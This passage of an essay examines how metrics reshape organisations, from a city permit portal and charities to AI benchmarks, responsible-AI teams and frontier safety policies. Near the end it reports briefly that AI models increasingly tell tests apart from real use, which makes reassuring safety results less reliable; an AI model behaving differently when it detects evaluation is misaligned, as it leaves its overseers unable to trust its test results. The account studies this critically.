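A city office can put its own staff under similar pressure without an outside funder. In *Public Technologies Transforming Work of the Public and the Public Sector*, Kim, Ramey and colleagues (2024) studied the building department of a medium-sized city in the north-eastern United States. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department moved permit applications to a web portal called OneStop, using software from Accela that it had already used internally for ten years. The researchers interviewed nine employees, four of them managers, and 13 people outside the department, including shop owners, architects and contractors.

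Applicants used to bring in paper forms, and an employee would ask what they intended and put it into the department's terms. Now applicants enter everything themselves, and staff have to guess what they meant. One architect said that OneStop has the same questions for every project, although many often do not apply.

The old conversations were not always fair. One business owner recalled an employee yelling at her because she had not brought everything the department needed, and experienced applicants sought out employees who were easier to deal with. Managers hoped that OneStop would treat everybody alike. But first-time applicants, who had needed the conversations most, found it hardest to do without them.

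The department judges itself mainly by how fast it handles permits. City ordinances set a time limit for each type, such as 30 working days for commercial buildings, and the department's leaders thought they were doing very well. But if the clock restarts with every submission, a baker whose plans the department rejects twice could wait 90 working days, plus the time she spends redrawing them, while the department meets its target all three times. Kim and colleagues wanted to audit how the department treated different applicants, but the public data did not show how long the process took, any delays, or whether a business was minority-owned.

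Each inspector had specialised in one field, such as fire safety or electrical work, and expertise in the building code helped people get promoted. The department then began to train inspectors for "combination inspections" covering several fields, and it became harder to rise on individual merit. A contractor said that new recruits were college graduates with degrees in project management. One employee called the result "a very factory-like system". The employee may not have meant this as a complaint, since Kim and colleagues also cite this employee as evidence that the leadership liked OneStop's analysis tools.

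Specialist knowledge was still useful. According to one architect, applicants could talk to only one expert on the building code, and different readings of the code still caused delays. Under Crozier's theory, that expert would have a good deal of influence over individual projects, but a specialist inspector whose managers care mainly about the time limit would have less.

Supervisors had previously used a rough formula, which one of them called "swag math", to estimate how much work each examiner could handle. OneStop let them track employees' output directly and use the results in decisions about budgets, workloads and hiring. Support staff noticed more documentation work and closer monitoring. One said that supervisors loved the system but that staff might prefer less thorough records.

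Employees also found uses for the data. Inspectors used OneStop to deal with inconsistent readings of the code, and staff looked for the causes of failed inspections, such as users' mistakes or wrong settings. If staff find that 40 out of 100 failures came from the same misread question, they have a stronger argument for rewriting it than if they only remember a few angry phone calls.

It is hard to tell how much of the change OneStop caused. Kim and colleagues report that managers introduced the portal because they already wanted standard service. The department was also short of staff, and the evidence about earlier years comes from people's memories. The system probably strengthened goals that managers already had, as the benefit-cost ratio did for the Army Corps of Engineers.

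### Why technical staff gained so little

The trainee who spent 12 hours a week on the funder's database gained no authority from running this measurement tool. She presumably could not change which data it collected, and her employer could easily have found someone else to type. Under the theory of Hickson and colleagues, a person so easy to replace should have little power. The telecom company's data scientists were in a much better position because management relied on their models.

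Many charities have nobody in that position. One youth organisation had no full-time evaluator, and its associate director saw no point in collecting information just to hold it. Several others employed people to create and analyse data, and some held "data summits" twice a year. But an analyst inside a charity has limited control if a funder chooses the survey and the state decides which follow-ups count.

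platform.coop's *The Potential of Data Cooperatives in the Nonprofit and Social Service Sectors*, which also draws on research with youth organisations, describes outside bodies that build and manage the data systems and use funding to make organisations take part. Decisions then tend to follow the interests of whoever controls the systems. The article also acknowledges that the actual effects of these systems are unclear and that researchers have studied them too little.

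The claim that control passes to technically skilled members therefore does not hold in most of these cases. Funders gained influence over the charities' daily work. A funder that once asked for a yearly total can now specify what a youth worker records about each child. In the building department, supervisors gained influence over inspectors and support staff. Both funders and supervisors already had power, from money or from rank, and the shared system extended it.

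Fink and VeLure Roholt suggest that funders should adapt to charities' own data systems, since funders have more resources to manage the technical work. This would have spared the trainee her retyping. But a funder with 50 charities would then have to reconcile 50 sets of records, and some of the figures might no longer be comparable. A funder might reasonably accept losing comparability for information it hardly uses, but this would be harder to accept for figures used to decide which programmes continue.

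Even leaders may learn less from a shared database than they expect. For *Bottom-Up Organizing with Tools from On High*, Khovanskaya, Sengers and Dombrowski (2020) interviewed 23 people, nearly all current or former field organisers, about how American trade unions use data. Organisers rate how strongly each worker supports the union, for example from 1 (an active leader) to 4 (an opponent), and union leaders use the ratings to decide when to call a vote. Networked databases limited organisers' discretion, but organisers found ways around them and used their local knowledge to challenge campaign strategy. Before a vote at a Volkswagen plant in Chattanooga, Tennessee, the United Auto Workers' data showed a clear majority for the union, but the union lost. A later analysis attributed the loss partly to the employer's campaign against the union. It attributed the mistaken count to a failure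 to involve workers in the union's own campaign, since the ratings may have relied too much on what workers told union staff and too little on whether they had joined in collective action.

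## Benchmarks in machine-learning research

Like many charities, AI researchers got their standard measure from a funder. In the 1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research with possible military uses, began comparing researchers' programs on the same test data. Such a test, with a fixed set of items and a scoring rule, is called a *benchmark*. Benchmarks are now the main way of judging work in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples.

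*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the history of benchmarking in AI research through archives, 45 interviews and 90,000 papers. It argues that benchmarking rescued the field, helped one method become dominant and then narrowed the range of research. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how benchmarking turned research into organised competition. These historical and sociological studies can show who wanted benchmarks and how researchers responded, but they cannot test what would have happened without them.

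### How DARPA judged research before it had scores

For about three decades, DARPA gave a few elite laboratories grants worth millions of dollars and attached little in the way of conditions. An early director's rule was to fund people rather than projects. Some of the researchers it funded also met agency staff for a few days at a time to help plan the next year or two of research.

Many programme managers could not assess the work themselves. According to a DARPA-commissioned history that Koch and Peterson quote, managers in the 1980s judged presentations partly by the speakers' body language and perspiration. Grantees kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing one another.

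The researchers also disagreed about what they were trying to build. Some wanted to copy human reasoning, others preferred formal logic, and a few imitated the brain. They demonstrated their programs on toy problems, such as puzzles and simulated blocks, but success there rarely carried over to harder tasks. In the late 1980s the market for expert systems, which reason from rules that specialists supply, collapsed, and the field lost much of its funding.

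### How a speech contest settled an argument

In 1985, DARPA had a small budget for speech recognition, and a programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed awarding it by competition. His successor Charles Wayne, whom Orr and Kang credit with the whole scheme, organised the first contest in 1987. Each team's program transcribed recordings that were new to it, and the program that got the most words right won. The winner got the grant, but every team had to share its methods. A government standards body, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the evaluations as a neutral party.

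The score was crude because it counted every word equally. If a recording contains 1,000 words, a program that gets 920 right scores higher than one that gets 900 right, even if the higher-scoring program omitted the "not" from an order not to fire.

Two programs took part in 1987. The one from Carnegie Mellon University relied on rules about language. The other, from the contractor BBN Technologies, used a hidden Markov model, which uses recorded examples to estimate which words most probably produced a sequence of sounds. Theory-minded linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when more teams competed.

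The contest showed only that the statistical program transcribed more words. The linguists could still have been right about how people understand speech, but DARPA was paying for transcription. The contest therefore settled the dispute partly by changing the question, and researchers who still cared about how people understand speech had to find other funding.

DARPA gained control over researchers who had once helped to set its agenda. It now chose the problems, divided them into tasks and decided how to score them. One researcher complained that it was like being back in first grade. As Orr and Kang point out, this shift fits Porter's argument better, because a field that outsiders distrusted accepted a public rule in return for money. It does not fit the claim that control passes to technically skilled members, because the programme managers needed no special skill to read a score. Some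 laboratories joined the contests even without DARPA funding, and researchers began to score their own programs every hour.

### Research as a competition

Orr and Kang find an earlier benchmark at Bell Labs, where Highleyman and a colleague had 50 people write out the alphabet and ten digits. Highleyman offered to mail copies of the 1,800 characters to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping. He called the collection an incomplete and temporary standard, but other laboratories adopted it because it was available.

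Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4 per cent of hand-printed characters, but it recognised only 19.6 per cent of those in Highleyman's shared data. The handwriting was different, so the first figure may still have been correct, but researchers could no longer assume that the method worked on other people's writing. Bledsoe later trained his program on characters from 40 of Highleyman's writers and tested it on the remaining ten. This was probably the first recorded use of separate training and test data, which prevents a program from scoring well just by memorising the examples.

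A test also becomes less reliable when many people keep trying it. If 1,000 teams guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, the average score will be about 50, but the best will probably be about 66. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that statisticians would have locked test sets in a vault, whereas machine-learning researchers put them on the internet.

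In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own. It released 100 million past ratings for training and kept one of its two test sets private. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries took part in the contest. A public leaderboard showed their progress, and contestants kept refreshing it in the last hours.

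A team led by AT&T researchers won Netflix's $1 million contest in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. The company had also begun to stream films, so it could see what customers watched and relied less on their ratings. Orr and Kang take this as a warning about contests that ignore practical value. But the prize gave contestants good reason to maximise their score, and Netflix still decided for itself whether the winning program was useful.

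### Why high scores came to depend on computing power

ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, was the benchmark that changed the field most. According to Princeton Engineering, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, her students and crowd workers had compiled millions of images by 2010. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a program called AlexNet beat every rival by more than ten percentage points.

AlexNet was a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple calculations and adjusts the numbers in them, called *parameters*, to reduce its errors. Its design was nearly identical to that of LeNet, a network from 1989, but it had 60 million parameters where LeNet had 10,000. AlexNet's creators could train a network that large because they used graphics chips, which were developed for video games and film effects.

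With deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, researchers could then dependably raise a score by adding data and computing power. Other methods could not exploit either as fully. For a researcher who needed a record result to publish a paper, the safest approach was to improve the best existing network slightly.

The networks also became more expensive to run. The *transformer*, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017, handles text better than earlier networks, but doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computing it needs. Training a large network also took considerable engineering skill, since it could involve thousands of failed attempts.

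Skilled engineers could therefore do little without an employer who could afford the chips. Koch and Peterson report that the American government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Control over the direction of research moved from government and universities to these companies. The companies would probably have gained a lot from deep learning even without benchmarks, because they already had the data and the computers. But benchmark results showed everyone, including the companies' managers, that spending more on both would improve performance.

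### Which research aims lost standing

In the 1990s and 2000s, accuracy was already the most important measure, but researchers also valued other qualities. Many papers included a *learning curve*, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed whether a method could learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these graphs. Koch and Peterson describe several aims that suffered as networks grew.

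| Aim | What researchers had valued | What large networks required or produced |
|---|---|---|
| Economy with data | Learning from few examples | Datasets on the scale of the internet |
| Economy with computing | Training in a reasonable time | Thousands of graphics chips |
| Simplicity | No more parameters than necessary | Billions of parameters |
| Explanation | A model that people could inspect | A model whose workings were mostly obscure |

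Mathematical theory also became less important. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award at a leading conference in 2017, they compared deep learning to alchemy because researchers could not explain why it worked. Yann LeCun, who had designed LeNet, replied angrily that keeping to methods with a good theory was like looking for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there.

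Paper counts are weaker evidence of goal displacement than they seem. Deep-learning papers multiplied after 2013, while research on other methods stayed roughly level. A method with 500 of a field's 2,000 papers has a 25 per cent share, which falls to 5 per cent if the field grows to 10,000 papers and the method still produces 500. The change in publishing standards is stronger evidence. The main conferences and journals gradually came to require a record score instead of theoretical novelty, although a record score did not guarantee acceptance.

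It is also hard to separate the effect of benchmarks from the merits of deep learning. Researchers may have abandoned other methods simply because neural networks did more of what they wanted. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related account of the same history, describes a "symbiosis" between benchmarks and deep learning. Benchmarks favoured large networks, which were so opaque that other scientists found it hard to judge them any other way. This explains why the narrowing could continue without anyone planning it, but some narrowing would have been sensible anyway if one method was much better.

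Koch and Peterson do not claim that the field would have done better without benchmarking, because they think that work on narrow commercial tasks brought AI closer to its founders' dream of general intelligence than three decades of free exploration had. Progress in language models since then has strengthened their point. So researchers gave up some scientific aims, especially explanation, but made progress towards general intelligence, the field's oldest aim.

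Structural biologists now face a similar choice. AlphaFold, a program from Google's DeepMind, predicts protein shapes so well that it effectively solved the field's long-running benchmark contest, but it does not explain how proteins fold. Biologists can build on its predictions and move to other problems, or keep trying to explain folding.

### What common tests made possible

Hidden Markov models were unfashionable before 1987, and so were neural networks before 2012. A committee of experts might well have refused to fund either. A common test let their supporters win without first persuading the experts, which is probably the best argument for benchmarks. According to the Max Planck Institute's page, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", and the deep-learning revolution was a triumph for them.

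Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, think that ordinary benchmarks no longer meet the needs of generative AI, but they defend open competitions. Several of them worked at Kaggle, Google's platform for such competitions, so they had an interest in promoting the format.

These winners were outsiders only in a limited sense. BBN was an established contractor, and researchers at AT&T, a large telecom company, led the team that won the Netflix contest. An unknown researcher with a good idea can still enter a contest, but has little chance of winning without many chips when model size determines the score.

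Before benchmarks, deliberation about AI was often poor. Rival schools talked past one another, and funders relied on a small circle of friends. Benchmark contests produced results that rival schools had to explain. But later, benchmarks reduced the influence of peer review and theory, through which researchers had weighed accuracy against simplicity and other aims. The field lost more deliberation in this later period than in the earlier one.

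### What a language model's score means

Koch and Peterson's history ends in 2021. Since then, companies have built their businesses on large language models, which produce text in response to almost any request. OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code for its models after 2020, so outsiders relied more on the models' scores and behaviour to judge them. When Google introduced its Gemini models in 2023, it reported results on more than 50 benchmarks and claimed the best result on 30 of them.

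Many requests to a language model have no single right answer. A website called Chatbot Arena therefore asks users to choose the better of two models' answers, and uses their choices to rank the models with a rating system like the one used in chess. Users can consider several qualities at once, but nobody knows which ones they considered or whether they could recognise a mistake.

Benchmarks with fixed answers have a different problem with *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. According to a summary in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), more than half of the benchmarks relied on a disputed definition of what they were testing or gave none, and slightly less than half offered no argument or evidence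 that they measured it. A benchmark without this evidence may still be good, but someone who reads that a model is best at "reasoning" cannot tell which ability was tested.

Even a good benchmark wears out as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express a question's power to separate the leading models as

φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where *θ* is the question's difficulty and *c* is the ability of the leading models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that every model can answer, or that none can, does not separate them. The last term, *z*, runs from 0 to 1 and shows how far developers or models have already seen the question or prepared for it.

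If every leading model correctly answers the same 400 of a benchmark's 500 questions, and none correctly answers another 50, only the remaining 50 can separate the models. A lead of ten questions is then 2 percentage points on the leaderboard, but 20% of the questions on which the models differ.

When benchmark questions become too easy, experts have to write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing questions rises faster and faster with difficulty, and they found that experts who can write harder questions are paid more on one hiring platform. A company that makes a benchmark pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit, so their model predicts that companies will spend too little on good tests. It also suggests that the few who can pay will have a lot of influence over what counts as progress.

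Branford and Kraft argue more broadly that laboratories gain prestige, citations and public trust by setting records. As the cost of competing rises, these rewards go increasingly to well-funded laboratories, which also create many of the most popular benchmarks. Other researchers can take part, but they have little say over what counts as success. For example, someone who improves a model for a language with few speakers may get little recognition because most popular benchmarks test only English.

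Branford and Kraft call this an avoidable structural injustice, meaning harm that arises from ordinary behaviour but that powerful organisations could prevent. Their argument is philosophical and draws on other people's studies, and they did not measure how prestige is distributed. Readers could accept the facts and still doubt their claim that unequal recognition among researchers amounts to oppression. Removing benchmarks might not make recognition more equal, since DARPA's money went to an inner circle when there were no scores.

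It is more troubling when companies influence their own results. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark made by the research organisation Epoch AI, and both kept this secret until OpenAI used the benchmark to advertise a new model in December 2024. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the company had used different models for different benchmarks to improve its Llama 4 family's results.

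### Who can declare a test dead

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that people had checked and selected from an existing benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that each task comes from a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source projects. The model has to write a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. Companies soon began reporting their scores on it whenever they released a leading model.

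OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark eighteen months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It audited the 138 of 500 tasks (27.6 per cent) that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of these, about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also concluded that leading models had been trained on some of the problems and solutions, which it compared to showing students an exam and its answers in advance.

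If the faulty tests rejected every correct solution that differed from the expected one, a model that solved all 500 tasks would score only about 84 per cent. A model that had memorised the expected solutions could score higher, so a better score near the top of the scale could reflect memorisation rather than better programming.

OpenAI had chosen the tasks and competed on them. It then told everyone to stop using them and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Law schools had no such power over the U.S. News rankings. A company in this position could retire a test when its rivals do well, or keep a bad one while it is winning. However, the audit gave a good reason for the decision, and Epoch AI now also labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI provides a useful second opinion, although it is not fully independent of OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath.

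Other companies could still report their scores, so OpenAI's authority depended on whether they agreed with it. OpenAI had more control over how the benchmark was used internally. According to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company developed such measures partly for its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it tracks dangerous abilities in its models. Completing programming tasks without help was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy, so faulty tests could have made a model look less capable, and therefore less risky, than it was.

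## How safety and ethics staff in technology companies use metrics

OpenAI developed SWE-bench Verified partly to judge how risky its own models were, but a published benchmark shows little about how a company's staff use the score. Researchers have mostly tried to find out by asking staff. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of responsible AI, the industry's name for work on the fairness, privacy, transparency and safety of AI systems.

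### What 161 studies found

Deng and colleagues began their review with 45 papers they already knew, then searched databases and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, that gathered evidence from people working in industry. Of these, 106 used interviews, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and questions them about it. The reviewers want more long-term fieldwork, and they name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies to study. Their review suggests that nobody had yet published a study of those companies comparable to the two years of fieldwork in the telecom sales department.

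Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, but they criticise how companies treat responsible-AI work. More than 120 of the papers report that companies put it below building and releasing products. Responsible-AI teams are short of staff, and managers tend to put new posts into product development. Evidence about posts and time is needed to support the claim that metrics change a company's goals. However, a company that wants to sell products would put them first even if it measured nothing, so the shortage of staff does not show that metrics caused the neglect.

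Safety and ethics work has become more organised since about 2023. In earlier studies, staff often tested a system for bias on their own initiative, sometimes after what one study called "water cooler conversations". Later studies describe specialised jobs, regular testing and compulsory checklists. For some employees, writing good documentation now counts towards their performance indicators.

A 2023 study in the review found that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then picked some and used them to argue that a model was fair.

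Whether a lender's program is fair can depend on the metric. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans, and 60 people in group A and 40 in group B would repay. The program approves 40 people in each group, all of whom would repay. The approval rates are equal, so the program is fair by one common metric. It is unfair to group A by another, because it approves only two-thirds of the people in group A who would repay and all of those in group B. Choosing between these metrics means deciding what fairness is, and a data scientist could make that decision without anyone else noticing.

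### Arguing for ethics in a company run on numbers

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), co-written by the Christin who studied the newsrooms in New York and Paris, is a study of ethics staff in technology companies. It is based on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible-AI staff, and about 40 hours at public talks and conferences. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or just freer to speak.

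Ethics staff could rarely order a change to a product, so they had to persuade the product managers who controlled its budget and timetable. Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when any change might delay the launch. Most colleagues were friendly and agreed that ethics mattered, but said they had no time.

Metrics made it harder for safety and ethics staff to persuade their colleagues. Companies set a few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, that every team is supposed to improve. An employee whom Ali and colleagues call Dave said that quarterly goals got in the way however much people wanted to do a good job. Early on, someone had advised him that everything would change if the chief executive ever made ethics or fairness a North Star metric.

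James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, worked on the case for slowing some activity on its platform to prevent harm. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing, and he never saw evidence that strong. Suppose that slowing the spread of some posts would cost the company $2 million a year in advertising revenue. A short trial on some users could establish that figure. The harm from the posts may take years to appear, and it happens to people whose lives the company does not record. Managers then have a figure for the lost revenue but none for the harm, and they can easily treat the missing figure as zero.

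This is the strongest support in these interviews for the claim about deliberation, because a reason had little influence until somebody expressed it in financial terms. Another employee, Kate, avoided the problem by rarely using the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offering to help teams make a better product. That works for faults that customers would notice, but harm to people who never use the product is harder to describe as a quality problem.

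Engineers also wanted a number from the ethics staff. When one participant recommended tools for checking fairness, the engineers asked whether the threshold was 80 or 85 per cent. The question was reasonable, since they had a launch date and needed to know when they had finished. But often no law or agreed principle set a threshold, and a target can end discussion too early. A team aiming for 85 per cent would work to reach it, but would then have no reason to ask whom its system still fails.

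One director said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because "launches are reviewed, there are launch metrics". Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

The interviews do not show that companies discussed ethics more fully before they had metrics. Many of these jobs were new, and companies may not have discussed ethics at all before then. The evidence on control also does not fit the claim about technically skilled members very well. Some ethics staff were engineers or computer scientists, but product managers had the authority because they controlled launches.

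If Porter is right about distrusted experts, people in such a weak position would want numbers of their own, and several participants were trying to define a metric for fairness or ethics. Ali and colleagues doubt that this was the best use of the participants' time, since the goal might not be measurable and they could have been introducing practices likely to help. They warn of *means-ends decoupling*, in which people carry out a policy but it has little connection with the result it is meant to achieve. For example, a team could test every model for fairness and record the scores without making any model fairer.

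### Forms that data scientists ignored

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of work directly, though briefly, for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*. In 2023 they sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions at an unnamed technology organisation, about 22 hours in all, and interviewed five people. They could take notes but not record.

A governance team there had written standard templates for assessing a system's risks and offered training and personal coaching. The data scientists mostly ignored the templates. One skipped the sections on fairness and validation and filled in only what she needed to trace data sources. Another team completed the forms afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none.

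Like the one-euro leads in the telecom company's database, the completed forms satisfied a requirement without affecting the work. But data scientists at the telecom company gained authority from a standardised tool, while those in this organisation avoided one. Managers' priorities probably explain the difference. The telecom company's managers hoped that predictions would increase sales, whereas project teams in this organisation put client deadlines ahead of the templates.

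Nahar and colleagues then tried a different way of getting people to think about harm, using a language model to write surprising stories about how a participant's own system might hurt somebody. In one story, maintenance software gives a lift low priority because hardly anyone uses it, and the one disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours. In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. The trial was too short to show whether anyone later changed a product, but it suggests that people who tick boxes on a form can deliberate about harm when something makes it seem relevant to them.

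### Published safety scores and release decisions

Published safety scores may have even less effect than internal forms. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry, between November 2025 and January 2026. Participants from industry said that their companies needed safety evaluations for important decisions, but based these evaluations on user logs, user feedback and *red-teaming* (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) rather than on published benchmarks.

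One participant said that a good or bad score had no particular consequences, except that a good one let a company say its product was okay. He thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks for public relations. Another participant had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but did not know whether any company used it. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark.

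This looks like decoupling, in which companies publish benchmark scores but use other evidence to make decisions. But Li and colleagues recruited these five people mainly through their own contacts, and the benchmarks covered subjects such as bias, toxic language and mental health. Companies may pay more attention to tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. The participants were also not rejecting measurement in general, because a company can count complaints or successful red-teaming attacks. Companies rarely publish those counts, and outsiders cannot compare them across companies.

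Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) found in *More than Marketing?* that benchmarks affected some decisions. They interviewed 19 people in the United States, eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy. A low score was more likely to stop a model than a high score was to clear it. One participant called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Another described late nights when scores came out lower than expected and his team tried to slip in a better version before the release. But a software developer said they had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against it, because of a benchmark. These accounts are compatible if a low score mainly prompts people to look for a mistake and somebody then decides on other grounds whether to launch.

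A measure that only has to be high enough should shift goals less than a ranking does. A law school could gain from every extra point on its median test score, but a product team gains little from raising a safety score that is already high enough. The team still has a reason to keep its product from getting worse at whatever the benchmark tests.

Staff also had good reasons to distrust public benchmarks. One participant in the study by Hardy and colleagues compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for comparing two people's health. Another needed to test whether a model followed his company's own safety policy, which no public benchmark covered. Decoupling of this kind may be better than relying on a poor test.

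Ethics staff struggled to be heard without numbers, yet published safety scores often had little influence. The likely reason is that these scores often affected neither promotions nor budgets, whereas revenue and monthly users affected both. This supports the claim that an organisation's goals shift toward what it measures only where somebody has a reason to care about the result. Publishing more safety scores might therefore change very little inside a company.

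### What a safety score leaves out

Weaknesses in the tests may explain some of the distrust. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81 per cent tested only for risks the designers already knew about, and 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail results. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished more serious harm from less serious harm. On most of the others, a model that gives one mildly insulting answer in a hundred could score the same as one that gives instructions for making poison once in a hundred answers. The reviewers classified the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact counts as indicative.

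A refusal rate also does not show how often users ask for something harmful. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all queries

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and take the share of each type of query from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their inputs give the following results.

| Type of request | Refused (%) | Share of queries (%) | Answered, per 100,000 queries |
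|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Hate or toxic language | 95.1 | 0.14 | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6 | 0.79 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8 | 5.93 | 901 |

The paper's printed results for the last two rows are different and do not follow from its own formula. The model's refusal rate is worst for violence, but it answers nearly six times as many requests for sexual content because users make those requests far more often. The answers about violence could still do more harm, which neither column measures.

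Anyone can run a public benchmark, but only the company has full logs of what its users ask. Its staff can use them to estimate a risk that outsiders can only guess at. This may be one reason why the participants from industry preferred logs to published tests. Relying on logs also leaves control with the company, since a regulator or journalist who doubts its estimate cannot check it against them.

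### Who helps to make the measures

People often have little part in making the safety measures meant to protect them. According to Deng and colleagues, companies have involved users in testing more often since 2023, but usually through user experience researchers and after the main features are settled. Workers who label examples for training and testing have few ways to report biased instructions.

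The public may also have different priorities from staff. In a survey cited in the review, the public was more likely to put safety and privacy first, while AI practitioners were more likely to rank fairness above performance. Research on responsible AI also has a gap in whose views it includes, since only nine of the 161 papers had participants from Asia.

Even experts disagree about what counts as harm. Li and colleagues interviewed a developer who had asked mental health specialists to label examples for his benchmark. The specialists needed group discussions and several rounds of labelling before they agreed well enough. The developer treated their disagreement as an obstacle to a valid test. Another developer thought a benchmark should preserve such disagreement, because the stereotypes that matter in Western countries may differ from those that matter elsewhere.

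A single score usually hides such differences. Suppose ten people judge whether a model's joke is demeaning, and three say it is. A benchmark that follows the majority records the joke as harmless, even if those three are the only members of the group the joke is about. Yu and colleagues recommend asking affected communities whether a benchmark's scenarios match the harms they experience. That would take time and money, and four of the five developers interviewed had no plans even to update the benchmarks they had already published.

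## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

The benchmark developers Li and colleagues interviewed could rarely say what followed from a good or bad safety score. In a *frontier safety policy*, a company tries to decide this in advance. It names levels of dangerous ability, called *capability thresholds*, and the safeguards it will require once a model reaches them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. Most of these policies are voluntary.

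### How a danger becomes a decision

A company names a danger, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons, and then writes a threshold for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one of its thresholds in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) at the point where a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

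Staff then have to choose tests of whether the model gives significant help with a weapon, without asking anyone to build one. Suppose they ask 40 science graduates to plan a harmless laboratory procedure. Half use the model and average 55 out of 100, while the other half use only a search engine and average 40. Somebody has to decide whether a 15-mark difference amounts to significant help with a weapon, and that depends on how closely the exercise resembles the real work. A senior person then rules on whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

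How staff run a test can greatly change the result. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. One such technique, *best-of-N*, gives the model several attempts and keeps the best. A model that succeeds on 20 per cent of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89 per cent of the time. If the limit were 50 per cent, the model would count as safe when given one attempt and dangerous when given ten. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. But unlike a law school, which always wanted a higher score, a company that wants to release a model benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and testing badly is the easiest way to get one.

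Inconclusive test results can also make companies more careful. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Since no score had proved the danger, people in those companies must have judged the doubt serious enough to act on. Reassuring results are also becoming less reliable, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

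### Who advises and who has the last word

At Anthropic, internal specialists assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with a role in governing the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

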